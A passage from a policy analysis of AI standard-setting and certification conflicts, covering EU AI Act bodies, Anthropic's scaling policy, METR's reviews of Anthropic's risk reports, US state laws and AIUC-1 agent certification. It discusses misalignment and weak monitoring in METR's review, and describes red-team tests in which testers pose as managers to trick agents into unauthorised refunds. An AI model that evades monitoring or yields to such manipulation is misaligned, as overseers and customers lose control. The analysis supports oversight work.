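In biometrics, certifiers on the committee may also gain commercially from a standard that is late, incomplete or hard to apply in full, because a provider that fully applies the standards can do without a notified body. This differs from Premise 1, which holds that a certifier gains from a standard that more clients can pass. Providers would gain from a standard that is complete and easy. There is no evidence that certifiers have delayed the standards for this reason, and because both groups sit on the committee,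 each has a reason to watch the other.

The best argument for involving certifiers in writing standards is that they learn where a standard fails. Paragraph 7 limits how much of this they can pass on. Staff of notified bodies must keep everything they learn in assessments secret, except from the notifying authorities of their own member state or where a law requires disclosure. An assessor who finds that a system passes every prescribed test but fails in practice could describe the general problem to JTC 21 but not show the committee the client's test records. The notifying authority could see those records, but it does not write standards.

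Article 28 applies stricter rules to the authorities that check the certifiers. Each member state must have at least one notifying authority to assess, designate and monitor notified bodies, according to the European Commission's *Article 28*. These authorities must avoid conflicts of interest with the bodies they oversee. The people who assess a certifier may not decide whether to designate it, and the authority may not offer commercial consultancy or the services that certifiers sell, as ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 28 AI Act Notifying authorities* shows. Accreditation bodies face a similar ban.

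The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes a different risk, that enforcement may be uneven because national authorities are responsible for most of it. If one country's notifying authority were more lenient than the others, a provider could look there for a less strict certifier.

### Who sits on JTC 21

Outsiders cannot easily tell how many of JTC 21's experts work for certifiers or AI companies. National standards bodies appoint the experts, and the committee's online platform shows only which body appointed each one, not who employs them. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no official figures either. Under the CEN and CENELEC code of conduct, participants who use meeting information left out of the official minutes may not reveal each other's identity or affiliation without consent.

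In March 2025 a group within the committee sent its experts a questionnaire about the interests they represented. The Commission says that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, says that a few large companies dominate the work. Both could be right, because "independents" may include consultants with AI companies as clients, which is why the group wants consultants to disclose whom they represent. A large company can also pay several people to work on drafts full-time, while a charity may struggle to send one person to the meetings.

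Some of the participants are publicly known. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the group on inclusiveness. ANEC, a consumer organisation, has experts in every working group, and the children's rights charity 5Rights also takes part. The EU funds some of this work. ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year for all its work on standards, of which AI is one part.

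Certifiers can take part in writing standards through the national standards bodies, some of which, such as BSI, sell certification themselves. BSI ring-fences its certification business to keep it from influencing its standards work, but outsiders can't check whether this works without knowing who argued for which clause.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025 that the process for writing the standards was neither open nor balanced. When she opened an inquiry that September, Anjinho pointed out that the standards would involve discretionary choices about safety and fundamental rights as well as technical ones. This is a large part of the case for openness, because engineers can settle how to measure a camera's error rate, but how many wrongful identifications to accept is a political question.

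The Commission and the group disagreed about when the public's right to see documents begins. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission argued that drafts, agendas and minutes have no legal effect before a standard is cited, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. In a letter of 30 April, published with the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), Anjinho replied that the Court had not ruled on whether such documents should be disclosed.

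Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them. She also recognised its efforts to involve civil society, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency and suggested several ways to do so.

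The Commission's review can catch a clause that conflicts with the Act, but it is less likely to catch a lawful clause that suits the business of whoever proposed it. ASME's investigation in the Hydrolevel case missed a business interest of this kind. Rival certifiers on JTC 21 might object to a test that only one of them could run. A consumer group that read the draft during the public enquiry could also criticise the test, but would not know who had proposed it.

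By early October 2026, the Commission had proposed a new law on European standardisation that would add requirements on transparency and inclusivity, according to *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026). The Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it, so it may come too late for the first AI standards.

### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini. Notified bodies do not assess these models, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for them. Developers can instead follow a voluntary code of practice. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, organised the drafting and chose 13 independent experts to lead it. They took comments from about a thousand participants, including the developers, and published the code in July 2025.

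The Commission now judges compliance through the same AI Office. It can evaluate models, demand information and corrective measures, and impose sanctions, as Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, explains in its guide to the Act. A developer that follows the code gets no presumption of conformity, so the Commission could still find that the developer had broken the law.

The two roles are closer here than in the rest of the Act, because the office that organised the code also judges the companies that sign it. Premises 1 and 2 hardly apply, since the Commission sells neither certificates nor tests. A weaker form of premise 3 does apply, because officials who endorsed the code may be reluctant to conclude that a model can satisfy it and still be dangerous. They will also depend heavily on evidence from the developers, who write their own safety frameworks under the code and do much of the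 testing.

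## AI developers and governments that test against their own rules

Leading AI developers combine more roles than any body described so far. A developer writes its own limits on dangerous capabilities, tests its models against them, decides whether a model has crossed one and can rewrite the limits afterwards. Unlike ASME and Moody's, it is also the company being assessed. Under ISO's definitions this is first-party assessment, which cannot lead to a certificate. Customers and governments have to rely on the company's own reports and on the few outsiders it gives access.

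### One threshold, from definition to release

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and sabotage by AI systems. The automated research threshold covers AI that could do, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers. For now Anthropic considers only AI research under this threshold, partly because faster progress in AI could bring on the other dangers early.

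This threshold counts as crossed if Anthropic's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress reaches double its normal pace for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automated research.

Doubling means that one year brings as much progress as two years normally would. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so that is the threshold for a single year. But Anthropic also estimates the normal gain. If it estimated 12-fold instead of ninefold, the threshold would rise to 144-fold, and a 100-fold gain in one year would no longer cross it. The pace must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has observed over at least three model generations without significant help from AI, so the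 higher of the two baselines applies.

| Step | Who acts |
|---|---|
| Define the threshold | Anthropic |
| Gather evidence | Anthropic's staff, sometimes with tests by outsiders |
| Judge whether the models have crossed it | Anthropic, in a Risk Report |
| Review that judgement | A reviewer whom Anthropic selects and its Long-Term Benefit Trust approves |
| Decide on release | Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, under the 2024 version |
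| Change the threshold | Anthropic |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's (2026) version history, the Trust gained the power to approve reviewers in April 2026 and can now also request an outside review. The policy links its rules on outside review to "highly capable" models, a category that the research threshold is meant to reflect. If Anthropic finds that its models fall short of the threshold, they may therefore also face less outside review, unless the Trust asks for more.

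As *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* explains, under the 2024 version the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, decided whether to release a model. They had to share their decision with the board and the Trust before going ahead. Anthropic describes its current governance commitments as similar. The judgement is now broader, because the company also gives its reasons in a Risk Report for thinking that the benefits of its models justify the risks. Until February 2026 the policy committed Anthropic to reduce its own risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that commitment because a careful company that paused alone might leave AI development to less careful ones. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone.

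Anthropic revised the policy four times between the February rewrite and July. One revision clarified the research threshold after readers found it ambiguous, and another changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes further updates to both thresholds since the previous report.

In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline. A new policy published at the same time extended the interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush. The reason was sensible, and an independent standard-setter might well have agreed to the change, but Anthropic did not have to persuade one. Not every revision has loosened the rules, as the Trust's new powers show.

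### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR, a non-profit in California that tests frontier models, has reviewed several of these self-assessments. Its access and freedom to publish have varied between reviews.

METR (2026) carried out a preliminary evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten working days of access. Anthropic could review and edit the summary. METR was not paid for the work, but it still depended on Anthropic for access.

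Another review concerned *misalignment*, the danger that an AI system pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic concluded in its August Risk Report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low in July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and its feedback led to minor changes in the review but changed none of its conclusions.

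Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

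Anthropic's headline conclusion and METR's agreement with it leave out most of this. If the models are safe mainly because they cannot yet do enough harm, the conclusion may not hold for the next model. The reviewers worked from a document, so they could check Anthropic's reasoning but not whether its monitoring worked as described.

METR had already criticised the evidence in an earlier Risk Report, from February. Anthropic argued there that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low, based partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR (2026) found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the report's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have rejected it based on the report alone.

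By August the question was whether AI had doubled the pace of Anthropic's research. In its public report, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up but put it at less than double. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

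In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. When an estimate is this close to the threshold, small choices about data and wording can determine the result, and Anthropic made those choices about its own models. There is no sign that it chose dishonestly, and it gave METR the figures that cast doubt on its public wording.

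METR had much better access for the November work. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access much like an employee's. It said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic has also hired other evaluators, including the consultancy Accenture, and linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

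According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Readers can therefore tell how much they have to take on trust, but other researchers, who lack METR's access, still cannot check its judgement.

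OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the assessors credible but notes that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI agreed to outside assessment voluntarily, so nobody can force it to keep that promise.

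### The developers' case for testing in-house

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, said in a 2025 report on third-party assessments that outsiders can complement a company's own safety work but cannot replace it.

Part of the case for self-testing is that a developer's staff know how they built a model and where earlier tests went wrong, while an outsider may have only a few weeks to learn. Few outside organisations can test frontier models rigorously and keep what they learn secure. Even fewer experts know both how to draw out a model's abilities and how, say, a biological weapon works. Wide access is also a security risk, because somebody who steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) can run it without the developer's safeguards. The Forum therefore wants assessors to receive only the information they need.

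The Forum also points out that no technical standards exist for evaluating frontier capabilities. Outside assessors design their studies differently, which makes their results hard to compare. An outsider's test would therefore not necessarily be more reliable than a company's own.

It does see three uses for outsiders:

- They can confirm a developer's work by repeating its tests or checking its methods and reasoning.
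- They can test the same safety claim with different methods, or try to break the safeguards.
- They can lend the developer expertise that its own staff lack.

An outside expert who helps design a test under the developer's control adds knowledge but not independence, and the assessment is still first-party.

These are good reasons for developers to run many of the tests, but weaker reasons for letting a developer choose the threshold, and weaker still for letting it decide alone whether a model has crossed it. An outsider needs less inside knowledge to decide how much risk the public should bear than to build a test for that risk. The Forum itself mentions repeating a test when a developer reports that a model falls narrowly short of a dangerous level of ability in AI research, which is close to what happened at Anthropic in August. But under the approach it describes, developers decide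 when to bring in assessors and how deeply those assessors look.

Anthropic goes further than the Forum. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* says that third parties should probably decide in the end which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems and which cases are adequate. It suggests that, until governments set that up, standards bodies and auditors could do some of the work through voluntary arrangements.

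### What three states require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 turn part of this voluntary practice into law. All three require large developers of frontier models to write, publish and comply with a safety framework (DLA Piper, 2026).

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
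| Who writes the framework | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Must the developer follow it? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compulsory independent audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Who can seek penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

The legislatures chose the subjects that developers' frameworks must cover and left most of the content to the companies. SB 53, for example, requires a developer to describe the thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk and how it considers the results when deciding whether to release a model. The law does not set the thresholds. A developer may change its framework, but it must publish any material change within 30 days and explain the reason.

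California also requires developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risk, but neither California nor New York requires an independent audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. The law firm Akerman says neither state has a clear mechanism yet to verify that a developer follows its own framework. Both states can punish violations, but only after someone discovers them, perhaps an employee or an accident investigator.

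Illinois will require annual audits starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first comes under the rule, whichever is later. Descriptions of the audit's scope differ slightly. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations and an assessment of the internal controls meant to ensure it. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* and Wilson Sonsini refer to the Act's requirements for frameworks. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*, the auditor verifies compliance with the developer's own published framework but does not evaluate a model's capability or the adequacy of its safeguards.

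These descriptions are consistent because the Act requires a developer, among other duties, to follow its own framework. The auditor therefore applies two sets of criteria. Illinois wrote the first, which lists the subjects a framework must cover. According to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, these include risk assessment, cybersecurity, governance and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer writes the second, which contains the actual thresholds and precautions. Auditors in Illinois will therefore judge a developer mainly against its own framework on the questions that matter most for safety.

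The developer hires the auditor. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the auditor cannot have any financial interest in the developer other than its fee, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must also give the auditor whatever it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. These rules offer some protection, but the developer can still hire a different auditor next year, so its auditor faces much the same pressure as the auditors that factories hired in Gujarat.

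Skadden explains that auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices and have technical expertise in AI safety. Accountants have such standards for examining controls and records, but the Frontier Model Forum says there are none for testing frontier models. If that is right, auditors will have to work out much of the method themselves.

### What an audit of a company's own promises can show

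In Illinois, the developer writes the framework and an outside firm checks compliance, so the standard-setter and the auditor are separate. But the developer is also the auditor's client, and separating the roles does not help when the company being assessed wrote the standard.

Suppose a developer's framework commits it to testing whether each new model helps novices make a biological weapon, and to holding back any model that raises their success rate by more than 20 percentage points. An auditor can check whether the developer ran the test, recorded the results honestly and obeyed the limit. If the developer released a model that raised the rate by 26 points, the audit should reveal that. Moody's acknowledged that it had similarly departed from what it had published, but only years later and as part of a legal settlement.

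The auditor cannot say whether 20 is the right limit. A developer with a limit of 60 could pass with a far more dangerous model. The auditor also could not object if the developer had raised its limit from 20 to 30 one month before releasing the model that scored 26, provided it had published the change and given a reason. The audit also provides little information about dangers the developer never promised to test for, unless the Act requires the framework to cover them.

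A framework might not contain any numbers. If the developer promises only "appropriate safeguards in light of test results", an honest auditor would have to find almost any conduct compliant. The NYU centre therefore thinks the Illinois audits can serve their purpose only if developers publish concrete frameworks. But the law gives developers a reason to be vague, because a vague promise carries a much lower risk of a penalty than a precise one. This resembles premise 1 of the case for separation, in which a certifier gains from a laxer standard, except that here the developer gains directly from being able to pass.

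Anthropic already keeps its *Responsible Scaling Policy* separate from the frameworks it uses to comply with laws such as SB 53. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised the company for creating a weaker "frontier compliance framework", which he said contained no binding provisions on models used only inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. Auditors in Illinois would probably check the framework Anthropic publishes to comply with the state's law, rather than the better-known thresholds in the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Illinois requires frameworks to address internal use, so Anthropic may have to add provisions on it before the first audit, though it could still choose how strict to make them.

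*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises a more basic doubt about auditing at this stage. Cotra has worked on METR's investigations but wrote in a personal capacity. She thinks that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general for anyone to verify or disprove, and that no company has made public claims covering all the important questions. She therefore argues that outsiders should spend less effort checking claims and more producing evidence, and should publish as much of it as they can. Other scientists could then judge the evaluators too, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. She thinks shared technical standards are necessary in the long run, but says the common understanding needed to write them doesn't exist yet.

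The Illinois audits can still be useful despite her argument. An auditor does not need a mature science of AI risk to discover that a company skipped a test or ignored its result. If several audits find that developers interpret the same word differently, legislators may also get a better idea of what to specify. For that to happen, auditors would have to describe such problems in the published version of their reports, not only in the version the developer receives.

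### Government testers

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the standards agency whose encryption programme issues certificates under FIPS 140. CAISI publishes voluntary guidance on AI and tests models, often under agreements with their developers. It could in principle come to both set standards and certify compliance, but it does not certify AI models, and its guidance contains no pass mark against which to certify them.

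The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute also writes methods and applies them. In 2024 it released Inspect, free software for running evaluations, which lets developers and researchers check or adapt its methods. The institute does not certify models either. The same year, it said that its tests were not comprehensive and that it did not aim to designate any system as "safe".

Neither body sells certificates, so neither has the financial reasons described in premises 1 and 2 to weaken a standard. But CAISI may have a different conflict, because the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, has also asked it to defend American technology against burdensome regulation abroad. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American ones. The finding may well be right, but CAISI's mandate has some of the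 tension between promotion and safety that troubled the Atomic Energy Commission.

The United States moved closer to government approval of models in 2026. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at first, at the government's request. An analysis in Lawfare in October called the result a licensing system in practice.

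The framework adds early access but no certificate or public standard, and the government has shown that it can use other powers to stop a release. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Under FIPS 140, by contrast, a company can read the requirements before it submits a product, and anyone can look up which products have passed. If officials can hold up an AI model for unpublished reasons, they set the standard and judge compliance in the same decision, and outsiders cannot tell whether they treat two developers alike.

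## Private AI schemes that write standards and certify

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, writes a standard for AI agents, tests agents against it, issues certificates and arranges insurance for companies that earn them. An *AI agent* takes actions, such as changing a customer's booking or paying a refund, as well as producing text. ASME, Moody's and the Joint Commission also judged compliance with rules they had written, but AIUC adds insurance. Its founders argue that this gives the company a reason to be strict.

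### Who does what in AIUC-1

AIUC launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann (Fortune, 2025). Its standard, AIUC-1, has about 50 requirements on security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society.

AIUC described its certification process in its *Response to Consultation*, sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities. By its account, AIUC develops the standard, and outside auditors check whether a company has the required controls. AIUC runs the technical tests on the agent, reviews all the material and issues the certificate. It also accredits the auditors, as the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*.

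Schellman, which certified Anthropic to ISO/IEC 42001, became the first AIUC-1 auditor in February (Schellman, 2026). The firm's power differs greatly between the two schemes.

| Job | ISO/IEC 42001, as for Anthropic | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Write the standard | ISO and IEC | AIUC |
| Accredit the auditor | ANAB | AIUC |
| Audit documents and controls | Schellman | Schellman or another accredited auditor |
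| Test the AI system | Not part of the scheme | AIUC |
| Issue the certificate | Schellman | AIUC |
| Arrange insurance | Not part of the scheme | AIUC, with insurers |

AIUC both accredits auditors and issues certificates in the same field, which ISO's rules forbid accreditation bodies to do. However, its auditors do not issue certificates, so they are not really its competitors, and its "accreditation" is closer to a company approving its contractors. But an auditor who thinks AIUC's tests are too easy has to raise this with AIUC, which also decides whether that auditor can keep auditing.

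The tests nearly fit premise 2 of the case for separation, in which a certifier gains from requirements that only its own tests satisfy. Schellman sells AI red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), so it could presumably run some of these tests, but under its agreement with AIUC it collects evidence and writes reports instead. Using a single tester makes results easier to compare and keeps the test questions from developers. A second tester with access to the same questions could preserve both advantages and show whether AIUC was grading too leniently.

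Other organisations have some influence on the standard's text. Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional accreditation, says that AIUC developed the standard with the research organisation MITRE, the Cloud Security Alliance and a Stanford laboratory. It also says that more than 250 security leaders from large companies back the standard. Many of those companies presumably buy AI agents and would suffer if a certified one failed, so they have reason to want strict requirements. But backing a standard gives them less influence than a vote on it would, and AIUC still owns the standard.

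### One agent from application to insurance

AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the company seeking certification chooses which agent, tools and data the certificate will cover, as Zeltser explains. For example, an online shop could submit a voice agent that can pay refunds of up to $100 and leave out another agent that changes delivery addresses.

AIUC's staff then compare the agent with the standard and help the company fix any gaps before the audit, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. They might notice that only the agent's written instructions mention the $100 limit, and advise the shop to enforce it in the payment software. A product certifier working under ISO/IEC 17065 could not give this advice, however useful, but AIUC will test and certify a system that it has helped to correct.

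An outside auditor then reviews production code, configuration and logs. AIUC's submission to the Financial Stability Board gives the example of an unauthorised refund. The auditor would look for settings that restrict the agent to approved tools, limits on the size or rate of transactions, and a record of each tool use. Human approval of sensitive actions is a supplemental control, which the shop may not have selected.

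AIUC then tries to make the agent misbehave. A tester might claim to be a manager, ask for a $900 refund or try to get another customer's address. The voice company ElevenLabs went through more than 5,000 such simulations, according to Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance*.

The whole process takes four to eight weeks. The certificate lasts 12 months, with a technical retest at least every three months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. The certificate reflects only the annual audit, so Zeltser advises buyers to also ask for the latest retest results.

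Speed is the best argument for combining the roles. AIUC updates its standard every quarter, so if a trick defeats an agent in one round of tests, the standard can require agents to resist it a few months later. The US encryption programme has been far slower.

Once certified, the shop may buy insurance. ElevenLabs says it was the first company with a policy based on AIUC-1. The policy covers financial loss from an agent's false statements and data leaks, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026).

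### Who pays when a certified agent fails

Zack Korman, whom Zeltser cites, argues that AIUC's structure creates conflicts of interest at every step. AIUC writes the standard, so it can set requirements that many customers will pass. It accredits the auditors, which gives it power over people who might criticise it. It also tests and certifies agents, and it gains a customer when an agent passes and may lose one when an agent fails. Each certificate is also a chance to sell an insurance policy. The auditors have a conflict too, because the company under audit chooses them and they compete for repeat business. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings that the debt issuer pays for.

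AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hit AIUC directly. This argument has some merit. S&P did not have to compensate investors each time a bond it had rated AAA defaulted, but an insurer that covers a dangerous agent has to pay the claims. If AIUC carried all the losses itself, it would have a strong financial reason to refuse to certify dangerous agents.

AIUC apparently carries much less of the risk. Media reports cited in Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* say that AIUC is not a licensed insurer but works with one, and name Beazley as a partner. TBPN Digest likewise reports that AIUC relies on existing insurers' balance sheets. When ElevenLabs announced its policy, AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, said that "leading insurers" were offering the cover, according to Content Engine's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance*. A firm in this position usually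 earns a commission for arranging and pricing policies. It may earn more if claims are low, and can lose the insurer's business if they are high. AIUC's own share of any loss does not appear to be public.

An invented example shows why that share matters. A certifier charges $50,000 for a certificate and earns a 20% commission on a $100,000 premium, so it makes $70,000 per client. The other $80,000 of the premium goes to whoever bears the losses. The certifier can relax one requirement to admit a riskier client, whose AI agent will cause an average of $180,000 in claims a year. The insurer trusts the certificate, so it charges this client the usual premium.

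| Certifier's share of the losses | Certifier's expected gain from the risky client |
|---|---|
| None | $70,000 |
| 10% | $60,000 |
| 70% | $0 |
| 100% | −$30,000 |

The certifier would lose money on the risky client only if it had to bear more than 70% of the losses. With a smaller share, only the fear of losing the insurer's future business would stop it from certifying that client.

AIUC could not cover a very large loss anyway. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) reports that the company has since raised $40 million and describes its premise that a $20 coding agent can cause $200 million of damage. Even if the $40 million came on top of the first $15 million, and AIUC had spent none of the total, it could pay little more than a quarter of such a loss.

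Certified companies also do not have to buy the insurance. If a certified company has no policy and its agent fails, AIUC pays nothing, although AIUC's reputation may suffer.

The partner insurer may therefore be a better safeguard than AIUC's own exposure. It has money at stake, it did not write the standard, and it can refuse to cover agents that AIUC has passed. But it can only judge well which agents to refuse if it examines the test results itself. Nobody has many years of claims on AI agents to learn from, so an insurer may at first have to rely on the certificate it should be checking.

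Many harms would never lead to a claim. If an agent gives worse service to people with a certain accent, they may not find out, and if they do, each may have lost too little to sue. People hurt by a weapon that an agent helped to design may be unable to trace it to the agent. A loss above the policy's limit costs the insurer no more than a loss at the limit. Zeltser warns buyers to look closely at AIUC-1's safety and society requirements, because documents alone can satisfy some of them. The society requirements probably address many of the harms that insurers are least likely to pay for, so neither claims nor technical tests would reveal much about those harms.

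AIUC acknowledges some of these limits. It discloses its commercial interest in outside assurance and says certificates should never replace a financial institution's own judgement. It also warns that relying on a few assurance providers "can itself become a source of correlated false confidence". A provider that accredits every auditor and runs every test under its own standard is a good example of that risk.

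### Verifiers with a government licence

AIUC can certify without government permission. Independent verification organisations (IVOs) would also write at least part of the standard they apply, but a government would first have to approve them and could later withdraw its approval. Lawmakers in California, Connecticut and the US Congress have each tried a version of this idea.

California's SB 813 failed in the 2026 session. The bill would have shielded developers from liability lawsuits if they met standards set by a private organisation that the state attorney general had accredited, according to *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI.

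The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) creates a pilot that takes effect on 1 October 2027 and ends on 31 March 2031. The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Each applicant names the harms it wants to prevent and proposes an acceptable level, measurements and targets for each risk. It must also describe, where appropriate, how its methods fit with guidance from bodies such as NIST and ISO. The IVO thus writes the standard and judges compliance with it, and the state approves the plan.

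Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced the federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. The bill was still before House committees in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Its IVO rules would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Only a handful of companies meet both thresholds.

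| | California, SB 813 | Connecticut pilot | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Failed | Law, from October 2027 | Before House committees in September 2026 |
| Who writes the standard? | An accredited private organisation | Each IVO, with state approval | Each IVO proposes its methods; the Commerce Department approves them and sets minimums |
| Who chooses the verifier? | The developer | The developer, if it takes part | The developer |
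| Who pays? | Normally the developer | The Act does not specify | Normally the developer |
| Legal effect for the developer | A shield from liability lawsuits | Evidence it may use in some lawsuits | Meets a duty to have an assessment |

The legal benefit in Connecticut is small. Suppose a chatbot tells a patient to take a dangerous dose of a medicine, and he sues the developer for his injury. If an IVO had verified the chatbot against that kind of harm, the developer could show the court the verification, and the court would decide how much weight to give it. A verification that covered only data privacy would not be admissible. Neither would any verification if the developer had acted recklessly, misled the IVO or ignored a correction that the IVO required. The developer also could not use a verification against the state's attorney general.

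California's shield would have been worth far more, which would have made a lenient verifier more attractive. In the earlier example of ten developers, a certificate lost half its value when buyers noticed that the standard had become laxer. A shield keeps its value as long as the verifier stays accredited, whether or not buyers trust it. Buyers would therefore have had little reason to punish a lax verifier, and the attorney general would have had to notice the laxity instead.

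The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give IVOs a broader job than Illinois auditors will have. An IVO would also judge whether a developer's own framework was adequate, so it could object to a dangerously high limit that an Illinois auditor would have to accept.

The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A developer's precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh this risk. Congress would choose which risks count, but an IVO would still have to weigh possible deaths against benefits such as faster medical research. Kalkar and colleagues object to verifiers making such political choices. The Commerce Department's minimum requirements could narrow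 the choice, but the bill does not specify how strict they should be.

IVOs would report at least every six months, and the government would receive each report at the same time as the developer, so the developer could not edit it first, as Anthropic could with METR's early reviews. The developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it was addressing any recommended corrections, and the IVO would have another seven to judge whether that was enough. If an IVO found an imminent danger of catastrophe, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Commerce Department could also order an extra assessment to check an IVO's findings, much like the back-checks in the Gujarat trial.

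An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be unacceptably dangerous, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer ignored. This gives an IVO a good reason to report flaws, which certifiers are slow to do according to premise 3. But reporting a flaw could still lose it the developer's business. Because so few developers are large enough to need an IVO, each IVO might have only two or three clients, and losing one would greatly reduce its income.

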